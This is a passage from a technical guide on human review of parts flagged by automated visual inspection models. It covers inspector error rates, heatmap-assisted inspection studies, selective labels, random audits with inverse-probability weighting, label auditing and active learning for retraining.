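Keller (1989), in *Solder Joint Failure Detection*, studied solder joints in missile systems and commercial communication products and concluded that visual verdicts varied widely between inspectors. A review by See of inspection research from the 1950s onwards reports that no defect is detected by all inspectors and that detection is not stable over time. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) argues that an inspection result depends on the combination of inspector, item, instruments, method and criteria,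 and that plants too often treat the result as absolute.

Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is when defects are rare. Suppose two inspectors judge 100 brackets and each rejects five, but they reject only two of the same brackets. They agree on 94 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each inspector rejected 5% of the brackets at random, which is 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two inspectors can overlook the same crack.

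### What raises and lowers the error rate

An inspector has to find a mark and then decide whether it matters. See and colleagues describe a model that combines these two steps. Its predictions correlated at 0.8 or better with the observed detections and false alarms in all but one comparison across 11 datasets. People are least likely to do well at the search step. *Studies of Visual Inspection*, which examined how inspectors look at chips, explains that the eyes jump from point to point and take in little or nothing useful between stops. An inspector can therefore miss a scratch because the eyes never stopped near it.

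When defects are rare, people tend to miss a larger share of them, partly because they stop looking sooner. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021), which covers aerospace inspection, cites two studies in which inspectors used the likelihood of a defect to judge whether to go on searching. Rarity also affects how inspectors should judge the marks they find if they want to make as few errors as possible. Under that goal, an inspector with a *d′* of 2.5 would miss 11% of defects when half the parts are defective. The same inspector would miss 72% when only 1% are defective, because doubtful marks are then nearly always harmless.

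Real inspectors probably don't adjust that far, and they shouldn't. With the earlier bracket costs (500 euros for a missed defect and 10 euros for a scrapped good part), the same inspector should miss only about 16% of defects at a 1% defect rate, while rejecting about 6% of good brackets. Inspectors need to know these costs to choose a sensible limit. At one defect per million parts, See and colleagues consider human detection ineffective and recommend watching the production process for changes instead.

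Fatigue and pace also affect reliability. See and colleagues recommend at most two hours of continuous inspection. They note that too little time per part leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms, presumably because inspectors who keep looking start to flag harmless features. See recommends working breaks and searching for one type of defect at a time. *Modeling the Inspection Task*, a trade article in Modern Casting, recommends viewing the part in a planned sequence, which makes it harder to skip a surface.

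Unclear limits can hurt inspectors' accuracy as much as tiredness does. PharmTech (2010) describes a company whose inspectors were rejecting rubber stoppers for spots so small that supervisors could not see them even when the inspectors pointed them out. The inspectors had no written limit, so they counted every dot they could see as a defect. The company set a minimum size and gave each inspector a printed card for comparison, and within one shift the share of stoppers with spot defects fell back to 2–5%. This is one company's account, with no comparison group, but the share fell so quickly that the new limit is a likely cause.

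Poor viewing conditions also cause errors. An abstract in *Sample records for visual inspection process* describes a factory that reduced the use of magnifying glasses, replaced glaring templates, introduced a fixed inspection sequence and stopped inspecting components that had already been electrically tested. Afterwards, operators had less eye strain and fewer headaches, and customers found fewer defects. The factory made these changes together, so the results don't show which ones helped.

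### Why the escalation queue is different

The share of defective parts in the queue depends on the model that flags them. In the circuit-board data described in the first section, about 1% of the flagged joints had real defects, while at CERN about 62% of the flagged pictures showed a real anomaly. Inspectors at a station like the circuit-board one learn that flags are almost always false alarms, and may start approving flagged parts by habit. The low-prevalence effect should be much weaker at a station like CERN's.

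But escalated parts are also harder to judge. Suppose an inspector misses 5% of clear scratches and 40% of faint ones, and 90% of the scratches on the line are clear. If the inspector checked every part, they would miss 8.5% of all scratches. If the model rejects most parts with clear scratches, faint ones might make up 80% of the scratches in the queue. The inspector would then miss 33% of the scratches in the queue, even with the same skill and attention.

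Unfamiliar parts are harder to judge. An inspector who has judged thousands of scratches may never have handled a bracket with a new coating, and the written rules may not mention it. Experience with metal and knowledge of how the part will be used still help, but the inspector is making something closer to an engineering judgement than a routine inspection decision. If nobody at the plant knows whether the part is acceptable, inspecting it more carefully won't settle the question.

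A plant therefore has to measure error rates in the queue itself. It can do this by adding test parts without telling inspectors, after establishing each part's condition by other means, such as cutting it open or testing its function. With 60 defective test parts and a true miss rate of 20%, the estimate would usually fall within ten percentage points of the truth. The test parts should be as difficult to judge as the parts that normally reach the queue. If they are easier, the plant will underestimate its inspectors' error rates.

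### Inspectors with a score and a heatmap

The most relevant experiment on model advice took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The final sample of 48 workers averaged 13.8 years of experience. Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board, and learned that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the algorithm could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also got a heatmap marking where the algorithm suspected a defect.

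The team ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. The following table gives the average results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on good items and the accuracy on defective items).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
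|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| False alarms on good boards or clear X-rays | 4.8% | 0.4% | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and they took about five seconds per image with or without it. When the team repeated the factory task with people recruited online, the gain was 6.3 points.

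Workers who had only the score reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, below the 95.6% they would have reached by always following the algorithm. Those with the heatmap averaged 96.3%, slightly above the algorithm. No group worked without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the score made workers more or less accurate than they would have been alone.

The figures for wrong advice are very uncertain because they rest on so few cases. The algorithm's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. It was also wrong on five of the X-rays. The factory result therefore shows only that workers with heatmaps handled those five boards well. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong advice slightly less often than those without. The difference may be that workers can check a highlighted gap on a circuit board against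 a picture of a complete board, while radiologists have no such easy check for a faint shadow on a lung. Both groups of workers had that picture, according to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues.

The algorithm was right on 97.5% of the boards, and everyone was familiar with the products. An escalation queue contains the parts on which the model is least reliable, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary assisted inspection than about human fallback.

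### When the advice is wrong

To measure how bad advice affects inspectors, researchers need enough examples of it. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether a mould contained a faulty bar, and always saw the verdict of a simulated model. In half of the experiment, they also saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the verdict. The researchers placed the boxes by hand so they could control each type of error.

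The boxes made people faster, and people made fewer errors when a box marked the real fault. When the model correctly reported a fault but the box was in the wrong place, people made more errors than when they saw the verdict alone. Eye tracking showed that this was because they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. The boxes affected some people much more than others. Müller and colleagues also review three decades of research on visual cues, in tasks such as screening mammograms and luggage, in which the most effective cues tended to carry the greatest risk of errors when they were misleading.

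A heatmap is more likely to highlight the wrong area when the part is unfamiliar. For example, if a bracket has a harmless new stamp and a hairline crack, the heatmap may highlight the stamp but not the crack. An inspector who recognises the stamp as harmless might then approve the bracket without noticing the crack.

Experiments outside factories have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a richer display of the advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. People became more compliant without getting better at telling good advice from bad. At these rates, the richer display improves overall accuracy only if the advice is right more than about 47% of the time. Most production models easily exceed that on familiar parts but may fall below it on unfamiliar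 ones, as the river classifier in the previous section did at some new stations.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. It is the closest of these experiments to an escalation queue, although the items did not come from a factory. Showing people the model's two most likely answers clearly raised their accuracy when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Splitting the question into smaller ones, without showing the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance.

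Medicine has many more studies. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts 87 comparisons of people working alone with people assisted by a model, of which 76 reported positive outcomes. It also found that frequent false alarms added to reviewers' workload. These studies measure the average effect of assistance, which can be positive even if people do worse with assistance on the few cases where the model is wrong.

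### Designing the review station

An inspector who sees only the photograph has the same visual information as the model, so neither can see a crack that the lamp left in shadow. An inspector holding the part can tilt it, feel an edge or use a gauge. Photographs are still useful when the part is hot, dangerous or far away. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored tests in which teams of qualified inspectors looked for cracks by remote camera, as they do inside reactors. The results suggested that it is important to practice on specimens that resemble those in the field, which would apply equally to inspectors who switch from handling parts to viewing them on screens.

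The order in which the inspector sees the part and the heatmap probably matters too. If the heatmap appears first, it affects where the inspector looks. For doubtful parts, it is safer for the inspector to examine the part and record a verdict before seeing the model's output, then keep or change that verdict. This takes longer, but it lets the plant record how often the model's advice turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The inspector still knows that something flagged the part, but can be less sure of this if the queue also includes pictures that the model passed, as in CERN's practice.

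Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, proposes adjusting the display to the model's confidence. Above 90%, the screen shows little more than "OK" or "NG" (no good). Between 60% and 90%, it adds discreet cues, and below 60%, or in risky cases, it automatically shows the location, measurements and uncertainty. Aharari outlines an evaluation of the design but reports no results. The design would save inspectors effort on easy parts, but it shows the most model output where the model is least reliable. If the model confidently labeled a cracked bracket good, the inspector would see little more than "OK".

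Reference samples seem to help people resist bad advice. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), participants looked for visual defects in video games. Advice from a model improved their accuracy overall but lowered it when the advice was wrong. Participants who also had background knowledge about the defects caught more of the model's errors, though the knowledge alone gave no significant improvement. For brackets, the equivalent would be a set of physical samples with acceptable and unacceptable scratches, kept next to the screen. A new coating has no reference sample until someone decides whether it is acceptable, and the first approved bracket should then be added to the set.

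The station should also offer a "cannot tell" button. Without one, an inspector who can't judge a part has to guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guess from a confident verdict. Pressing the button should lead to a further check, such as another photograph (Aharari's design includes a button for this), a gauge measurement or a laboratory test. A supervisor should track how often inspectors press it, because heavy use may mean the photographs are poor or the rules unclear.

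### A second inspector and a final decision

A second inspector helps less when both inspectors tend to miss the same kinds of defect. Suppose each misses 10% of tears and 90% of misplaced foil, as the widest differences at Sandia might imply, and the two defects are equally common. Each inspector then misses half of all defects. If the plant rejects a part when either objects, and their misses are independent within each defect type, 1% of the tears and 81% of the misplaced foil escape, or 41% overall. Only 25% would escape if each inspector missed half of both types. A second inspector also adds false rejects. If each rejects 5% of good parts independently, the pair rejects nearly 10%.

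The Sandia experiment tested repeating only the uncertain inspections, which could save plants time. According to the 2014 slides, inspectors judged 100 tabs and then 40 that an earlier inspector had rated with low or medium confidence. See concluded in the final paper that this was neither effective nor efficient, although the preliminary results had suggested that it might improve accuracy. It probably failed because an inspector who never noticed a tear feels no doubt about the tab. A second inspector should therefore also check a random sample of the parts that the first judged confidently, without knowing what the first decided.

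Someone has to settle the remaining disagreements. Klein (2026), writing for an inspection software vendor in *Automated Visual Inspection*, recommends calibration sessions, a shared defect catalogue and agreed rules for severity, product zones and borderline cases. A majority vote can serve as a starting point, but difficult cases need technical review. On the bracket line, a named quality engineer who knows what load the bracket carries might make the final decision. The engineer should then add that decision to the rules so that the night shift can apply it to similar brackets.

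### The Los Alamos tool

Szklarzewski and colleagues, whose tests on shiny metal parts were described earlier, also built a review station with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Inspectors there used to open each photograph in a separate viewer and type their observations and verdict into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet did not record where on the part the inspector had seen the problem, so inspectors could not easily compare their judgements.

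The new software puts these steps on one screen. An anomaly detector produces a heatmap, and SAM, a general model for outlining objects, turns the bright areas into regions with sharper edges. The inspector, who always makes the final decision, accepts, rejects or redraws each region, then separately confirms the verdict on the whole image. The separate confirmation makes sense because an inspector may agree that a mark is real and still find the part acceptable. The software saves the outlines, the verdict and the review history together.

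Inspectors can also change the heatmap's threshold and smoothing. This may help on difficult images, but two inspectors can then see different highlighted regions on the same part, which could make their verdicts less consistent unless the plant fixes the settings. The described workflow starts with the model's suggestions and has no separate step for an unaided verdict, so it seems vulnerable to the problem Müller and colleagues found.

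Another module compares outlines drawn by different people, or by a person and a model. It measures how much the outlines overlap and how far apart their centres are. The distance between centres is useful because experts often agree on where a defect is but not on its exact edge. Trainees could use the same comparison to check their work against cases that experts have reviewed.

The laboratory was doing initial operational testing of the tool when the paper appeared. The tool is a good example of how to build a review station, but the researchers had not yet measured its effect on inspection time, consistency or training, and they report no comparison of inspectors' accuracy with and without it.

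### Does automation erode inspectors' skill?

The fallback works only if inspectors stay good at a job they do less often. Before automation, an inspector on the bracket line handled ordinary brackets all day and learned how much they vary. If the model sends inspectors only 1% of the parts, they see mostly odd ones. An experienced inspector can rely on earlier knowledge for a while, but a new recruit may never acquire it, and nobody may notice the loss until a new defect appears.

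Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) spent two years holding workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, they warn that workers may come to depend on automation and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems. See and colleagues also warn that when a machine takes over the search, an active task can become passive supervision, in which attention fades more easily.

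The argument is plausible, but little evidence from inspection supports it. Oppermann and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure anyone's skill before and after automation. The term "passive supervision" also fits someone watching a fully automatic line better than someone judging difficult parts at a review station. Klein argues the opposite, that new inspectors learn from supported reviews while experienced ones spend their time on the hardest decisions. He reports no measurements of skill either, and his company sells such systems.

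Oppermann and colleagues propose training that adapts to each person's experience, a searchable record of past cases, and ways to capture what experienced inspectors know but rarely write down. When the model is unsure, the screen could show similar earlier parts with the verdicts that people and the model gave. The researchers have not yet tested whether these measures preserve skill.

Regular practice without the model is a simpler remedy. Inspectors could spend an hour or two a week checking ordinary parts, including the audit sample, with the heatmap switched off. This would keep them familiar with the normal range of brackets, and the same work would also check the model's automatic decisions.

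The plant can also test whether inspectors' skill is declining. Twice a year, inspectors could judge a hidden set of parts with known answers, again without the model. If results fall at stations with automation but hold steady where people still inspect by hand, automation is the likely cause. The set should include some defects that the model usually handles alone, because inspectors no longer see those and would have to catch them if the model failed.

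## Turning inspectors' decisions into training labels

Engineers have to deal with three problems before they retrain a model on inspectors' decisions. A training label has to describe what the photograph shows, and an inspector's decision to ship or scrap a bracket may not match that. Inspectors also see an unrepresentative selection of parts, and some of their verdicts are wrong.

### Why a decision is not yet a label

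Inspectors often judge the part itself, not its photograph. At the Philips shaver plant, operators spend several seconds handling, inspecting and labelling each product, according to *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021). Suppose an inspector scraps a bracket after feeling a burr that the camera can't see. If engineers label the photograph "defective", the model trains on an image that looks like thousands of good ones. It may then treat an irrelevant feature, such as a drop of oil, as a sign of a defect. Inspectors also pass parts that look defective in the photograph, for example when a dark line that looks like a scratch wipes off by hand.

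Some decisions depend on factors other than the bracket's appearance. A customer in a hurry might accept scratches of up to 6 mm instead of 4 mm for one order, which manufacturers call a concession. If those brackets enter the training data as "good", the next model may go on accepting 6 mm scratches after the order ends. The plant may also scrap a whole batch because the steel was the wrong grade, even though the brackets look perfect in every photograph.

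An inspector may also have accepted the model's suggestion without looking closely at the part. The label is then a copy of the model's prediction, and retraining on it reinforces that prediction even if it was wrong.

To sort out these cases later, the plant has to store more than the verdict.

| What to record | What engineers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original image | Check whether the label fits what the camera captured |
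| Model version, score and threshold | Find out which version made an error and whether the current one still makes it |
| Whether the part was an escalation or a random audit, and its chance of selection | Estimate error rates for the whole line |
| The inspector's own verdict, from before the model's output appeared | Separate independent labels from copies of the prediction |
| The reason, including any concession and whether the defect shows in the image | Keep burrs and temporary exceptions from becoming misleading labels |
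| The inspector's confidence, including "cannot tell" | Send doubtful labels to a second person |
| Any later correction, with its source | Replace a wrong label after a laboratory test or a customer complaint |

With this record, engineers can count the burr as a defect the line has to catch, but leave its photograph out of the training data. They may also add a camera on that side. At Los Alamos, Szklarzewski and colleagues designed their review station so that finished inspections become structured data for retraining.

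### Defects that never come back as corrections

Even if every label is correct, the labeled cases can leave out the model's worst errors. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. It traces the problem's formal treatment in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. A 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes showed that this can distort estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is.

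In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model's own score determines which labels people see. A lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if the applicant scored high enough to get the loan. On an inspection line the selection is reversed, since a part gets a human label only if it looked suspicious to the model.

Suppose inspectors review 1,000 of the 50,000 brackets made each day, and the model confidently accepts every cracked one. None of the 1,000 new labels will then be for a cracked bracket. Retraining on them may improve the model's decisions about scratches and coatings, and the inspectors' records would show steady improvement, but the next version can accept cracked brackets just as confidently.

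Filling the gap with the model's own confident decisions as labels makes the blind spot worse, because each cracked bracket then enters the training data as "good". Abbassi and colleagues, whose filters for popsicle sticks and glass bottles were described earlier, used the model's own labels for images that passed both filters. Some wrong labels got through, but retraining improved performance on production images by up to 14%. Such labels can therefore help with a general shift, but they can't correct a confident error that passes both filters.

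Letting the classifier label images itself may not save inspectors much work. In *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022), a classifier labeled shaver images by itself if its calibrated confidence was above 95%. In the two tests that simulated a production stream, only 3% to 4% of the images qualified, and about 97% of those labels were correct. No images qualified when the threshold was 99%.

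Statistical corrections also have limits. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that selective labels are not enough to determine a model's average error without further assumptions. One common approach fits a second model to the labelled cases and uses it to predict the missing labels. If only scratches and dents had labels, this model would have to extrapolate from them to cracks. Another approach gives more weight to labelled parts that resemble the unlabelled ones, but this doesn't help with a kind of part that never gets a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the selection.

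The data often omit information that inspectors used to decide. If inspectors send the laboratory only the brackets that feel rough, for example, the laboratory's results come from a sample selected by touch, which the data may not record. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), removing this bias would require engineers to adjust for both the recorded features and the unrecorded information, which they can't do without a record of it.

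### Estimating escapes from a random audit

The most reliable remedy is to give every accepted part some chance of being checked by an inspector. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 escalated brackets are defective. If the plant looked only at those labels, it would count 100 defects found and none missed. Inspectors then check 490 brackets chosen at random from the 49,000 the model accepted and find one defective.

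Each audited bracket represents 100 accepted ones, because its chance of selection was 1%. Dividing every defect by its chance of getting a label gives an estimate of the total number of defects, *D*:

$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{100}{1} + \frac{1}{0.01} = 200$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if labelled bracket *i* is defective and 0 if it is good, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the bracket got a label. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is about 100 escapes a day, so the model and its escalation rule probably sent only half of the defective brackets to inspectors.

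A single defect is weak evidence, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 550 escapes, so the share of defects that reached an inspector could be anywhere from 15% to 97%. If 100 defective brackets escaped every day, the audit would find none of them on about 37% of days. If 20 days of audits found 20 defects among 9,800 brackets, the estimate would still be 100 escapes a day, but the interval would narrow to roughly 60 to 155.

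The weighting also multiplies inspectors' mistakes. An inspector who rejects 5% of good brackets would report about 24 false defects in the audit, which the formula would turn into about 2,400 escapes that never happened. A gauge measurement or a second inspector should therefore confirm each defect found in the audit. Missed defects distort the estimate less. If the inspector misses 20% of them, the estimate is about 20% too low on average.

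Auditors can sample some accepted parts more heavily than others if they weight each defect they find by the number of parts it represents. They might check 200 of the 2,000 brackets that scored just below the limit for review and 290 of the other 47,000. A defect found in the first group would then count as 10, and one in the second as about 162. Compared with sampling every part at the same rate, this estimates the number of missed defects more precisely if most are near the limit, but less precisely if most are defects the model confidently accepted, such as cracks. On a line that also rejects parts automatically, the plant needs a separate random sample of the rejected parts to estimate how many were good.

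In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) build an audit of this kind into a system for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A person labels every input the system flags and a small random share of those it accepts. The researchers prove that the weighted estimate of the system's miss rate is correct on average. They add a margin for uncertainty to this estimate and set the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a target such as 5%.

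At first, the system sends every input to a person until it has collected enough unfamiliar examples to set a safe threshold. In one simulation, 20% of the inputs were unfamiliar. If only 0.1% were, the researchers' upper bound on the length of this starting period would be at least 200 times as high. A starting period that long could be impractical for a factory.

The later *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains its scoring function on the unfamiliar inputs that people find. To keep its guarantee, it estimates the miss rate only from inputs collected after the latest retraining. A plant should likewise avoid testing a new model on audit images used to train it. The guarantee holds while the mix of unfamiliar inputs stays the same, but the miss rate can temporarily exceed the target when the mix changes. Both teams tested their systems on simulations and standard image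 benchmarks, not in a factory.

An escape found in an audit can also help engineers find others. They can search the stored photographs of accepted brackets for similar marks and ask an inspector to check them. This is usually better than giving one photograph of a crack a weight of 100 in training, which could distort the model because that photograph's lighting and background would count 100 times too. Engineers can train on any cracks they find through the search, but should leave them out of the estimate of escapes because they did not draw those brackets at random.

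### What a clean audit can prove

If an audit finds no defects, the weighted estimate is zero, but the true number may still be large. With a defect rate of *q*, the probability of finding none in *n* random parts is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no defects in 300 audited brackets is still consistent with a defect rate of about 1%, or roughly 490 defective brackets among the 49,000 accepted each day.

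To show that no more than 100 accepted parts per million are defective, a plant must audit about 30,000 parts and find no defects. At one minute per part, this takes 500 hours of work, or two months at 490 brackets a day. If engineers install a new model or the supplier changes the coating during that time, the earlier audits may no longer describe the current line. If the audit finds one defect, the plant needs about 47,000 audited parts to support the same claim. If the inspector misses 20% of defects, an audit that finds none must cover 37,500 parts instead of 30,000.

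Random audits are therefore good at finding common blind spots but too slow to verify very low defect rates. A plant that must verify such rates also needs other evidence, such as functional tests and customer returns.

### Repeat labels and disagreements

At the error rates used earlier, the inspector misses 20% of defective brackets and rejects 5% of good ones. Of the 1,000 escalated brackets, 100 are defective, so the inspector rejects 80 defective brackets and 45 of the 900 good ones. More than a third of the "defective" labels are therefore wrong, compared with about 2% of the "good" labels. A plant with limited time should check the "defective" labels first.

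A second inspector with the same error rates could judge those 125 brackets without knowing the first verdict. If the two inspectors' errors are independent, they will disagree on about 59, and a quality engineer then decides those cases (adjudication). If the engineer is always right, only about two wrong "defective" labels remain. Real inspectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The second inspector should also check a random sample of the brackets labeled "good", which still include the 20 defects that the first inspector missed.

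Cohen's kappa, the agreement measure from the previous section, can show whether labels are getting more consistent. If both inspectors judged all 1,000 brackets, these error rates would give 88% agreement but a kappa of only 0.46. Engineers should also calculate kappa for each type of defect. If inspectors agree on dents but not on scratches, the written limit for scratches may be unclear, and collecting more verdicts won't make it clearer. Until someone clarifies the limit, engineers can leave the disputed scratches out of the training data but keep them as examples for discussion.

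Labelling the 3,518 shaver images took close to eight hours, or about eight seconds an image. *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) estimates that a triage scheme to improve label quality could raise this to 24 hours. That is still modest for a dataset of this size, but tripling the labelling work on 1,000 escalated parts a day would be a serious expense.

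### The BowTie label audit

Software can help find labels that may be wrong. For example, engineers can train a model on nine tenths of the labelled images, compare its predictions with the labels on the remaining tenth, and repeat this with a different tenth each time until they have checked every image. An expert then reviews the images whose labels contradict a confident prediction. Removing those images automatically would be risky, because a correct label on a new kind of defect, such as the first cracked bracket an inspector catches, can also contradict the model.

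Szklarzewski and colleagues tried a related search on the BowTie photographs of shiny metal parts. Detectors of very different designs had all performed worse than expected, so the team suspected that some of the "good" training images did not show typical good parts. It ran each of the 19 detectors on the good images used to train it and marked every image that six or more detectors flagged. The team intended the marks to help experts decide which images to review first and did not treat them as new labels.

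The team then removed all the marked images and retrained the detectors. The table covers the ten detectors for which the paper gives results, and its averages and counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Macro F1 before and after removal | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten detectors | 0.787 → 0.815 | 0.572 → 0.699 | 0.728 → 0.649 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
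| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |
| Detectors that improved | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The results on the second profile are encouraging, but removing the marked images made most detectors worse on the third, possibly because some of those images showed unusual but acceptable parts. A detector trained without them would be more likely to reject similar parts later. Szklarzewski and colleagues conclude that experts should review marked images selectively and that engineers should not remove them all.

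The paper doesn't report how many images the team marked or what the experts decided about them, so it isn't clear how many labels were wrong. The test sets are small, and the ten detectors are those that scored best on the first profile after the removal, so those scores look better than they should. The paper also doesn't report what happens when the same number of images is removed at random, which would help show whether the marked images caused the changes or whether the detectors vary this much whenever their training data change.

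The search could also have missed wrong labels, because each detector had already trained on the images it was checking. If PatchCore has stored patches from a scratched part that someone labelled "good", the scratch will match those patches when PatchCore checks the part.

### Which parts to label first

*Active learning using weakly supervised signals for quality inspection* (2021) points out that inspectors can't label everything and that production can look quite different from one day to the next. Active learning means choosing the images whose labels are expected to improve the model most. These are usually images on which the model is uncertain and images that differ from the training data. Such choices are compared with random selection.

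Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest industrial evidence in *FuDU*. They looked for scratches, dents, abrasion and foreign objects on nuclear fuel rods. They trained a detector on 1,000 labelled images, then gave it another 2,000 in four batches. Of these 2,000 images, 295 showed defects. After each batch, they added the selected images and their labels to the training set and retrained the detector. The scores below are mAP50, which is the AP50 score described earlier averaged over defect types. Each is the mean of the four rounds.

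| How the images were chosen | Share labelled | Share of defective images found | Mean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.0% | 16.6% | 84.5 |
| Middling confidence | 13.5% | 63.4% | 87.2 |
| Disagreement among three models | 14.5% | 72.5% | 88.8 |
| Novelty alone | 14.6% | not reported | 89.6 |
| Novelty and uncertainty together | 15.4% | 99.3% | 92.2 |
| Every image | 100% | 100% | 93.1 |

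The confidence rule selected images in which the detector had marked a possible defect with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8. It found many false alarms but not the missed defects, because a dent that the detector never marks has no confidence score. Wang and colleagues measure novelty by the distance between an image's features and the nearest typical example of a normal or defective image. Their method can select an image even if the detector has marked nothing in it.

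The combined method scored nearly as well as training with every image labelled. Much of its advantage probably comes from the number of defective images it added, about 293 compared with 49 for random selection. Nearly 15% of the images showed defects, far more than on most production lines. Where defects are rare, a novelty rule would select many more good parts for each defective one. The paper doesn't report a test on a type of defect missing from the first 1,000 images.

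On a public set of solar-cell images, the combined method scored 85.7, compared with 81.2 for confidence and 79.4 for random selection. This comparison is less convincing because the combined method labelled 45% of the images, while confidence labelled 30% and random selection labelled 40%.

The benefit was much smaller on the Philips shaver images. Rožanec and colleagues trained five kinds of model on images chosen from a fixed pool, either by selecting the least certain first or at random. After a quarter of the pool had been used, the average AUROC was 0.859 when selecting the least certain images and 0.843 when selecting at random. The gap had halved by the last quarter, as expected, since both methods eventually use the whole pool. The choice of model mattered far more, with final scores ranging from 0.785 to 0.945 when the least certain images came first.

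Related research supports modest expectations. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) reports that inspection models trained with active learning were slightly less accurate than those trained on all the data, though they kept improving. According to *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), the labelling effort saved depends on the available images, the product and the selection method. In Abbas and colleagues' memory-bank experiments, the order in which an expert reviewed errors made no detectable difference.

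Prasad and Sharma (2026) note in *Hard to See, Hard to Label* that selecting only images the model is uncertain about often misses subtle, rare defects such as hairline cracks. Their method combines a measure of visual difficulty with a rule for including different kinds of object and defect. It found more rare examples than the alternatives in a company's thin-film images and in two sets of everyday photographs.

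On the bracket line, inspectors could start with a few examples of each new appearance, since the thousandth bracket with the same coating adds little new information. They could then spend their remaining time on uncertain parts, particularly types on which the model often makes mistakes. The random audit needs its own share of the inspectors' time, because any selection rule can consistently miss some images. Wang and colleagues' rule, for example, never selects some images that score low on both novelty and uncertainty. Giving those images even a 1% chance of selection would let the plant estimate how many defects they contain.

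## Updating the model from inspectors' corrections

Once engineers have labels they trust, they can use them to move the detector's threshold, edit its memory bank, fine-tune a network or retrain from scratch. These updates range from changing a single number, the threshold, to retraining, which can change every decision the model makes. Larger updates can fix more kinds of error, but they can also reverse more decisions that were already right.

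### Moving the threshold

Suppose a darker coating raises the scores of good brackets to between 1.4 and 1.6, above the rejection threshold of 1.3. Inspectors clear a few hundred of these brackets, and engineers raise the threshold to 1.65. The false rejects stop at once, and the change is easy to reverse. However, a bracket with the old coating and a faint scratch that scores 1.5 now passes too. If the line has data on each bracket's coating, engineers can keep the threshold at 1.3 for the old coating and use 1.65 only for the new one.

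A new threshold can't help when the scores of good and defective parts overlap, as they often do after a change in imaging conditions.

Engineers who adjust the threshold using only corrections from the review queue will tend to keep raising it. The queue contains only flagged parts, so inspectors' decisions can show that the threshold is too low, but only the random audit can show that it is too high.

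The same bias can affect how engineers recalculate the threshold. Suppose 95% of good brackets score below the current threshold, and engineers want to keep that rate. If they use only the good brackets that inspectors cleared in the queue, they are using the 5% with the highest scores. The new threshold would pass 95% of those as well, or 99.75% of all good brackets, and many more defects could escape. Engineers need a random sample of all good parts to calculate the threshold correctly.

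### Correcting for new lighting

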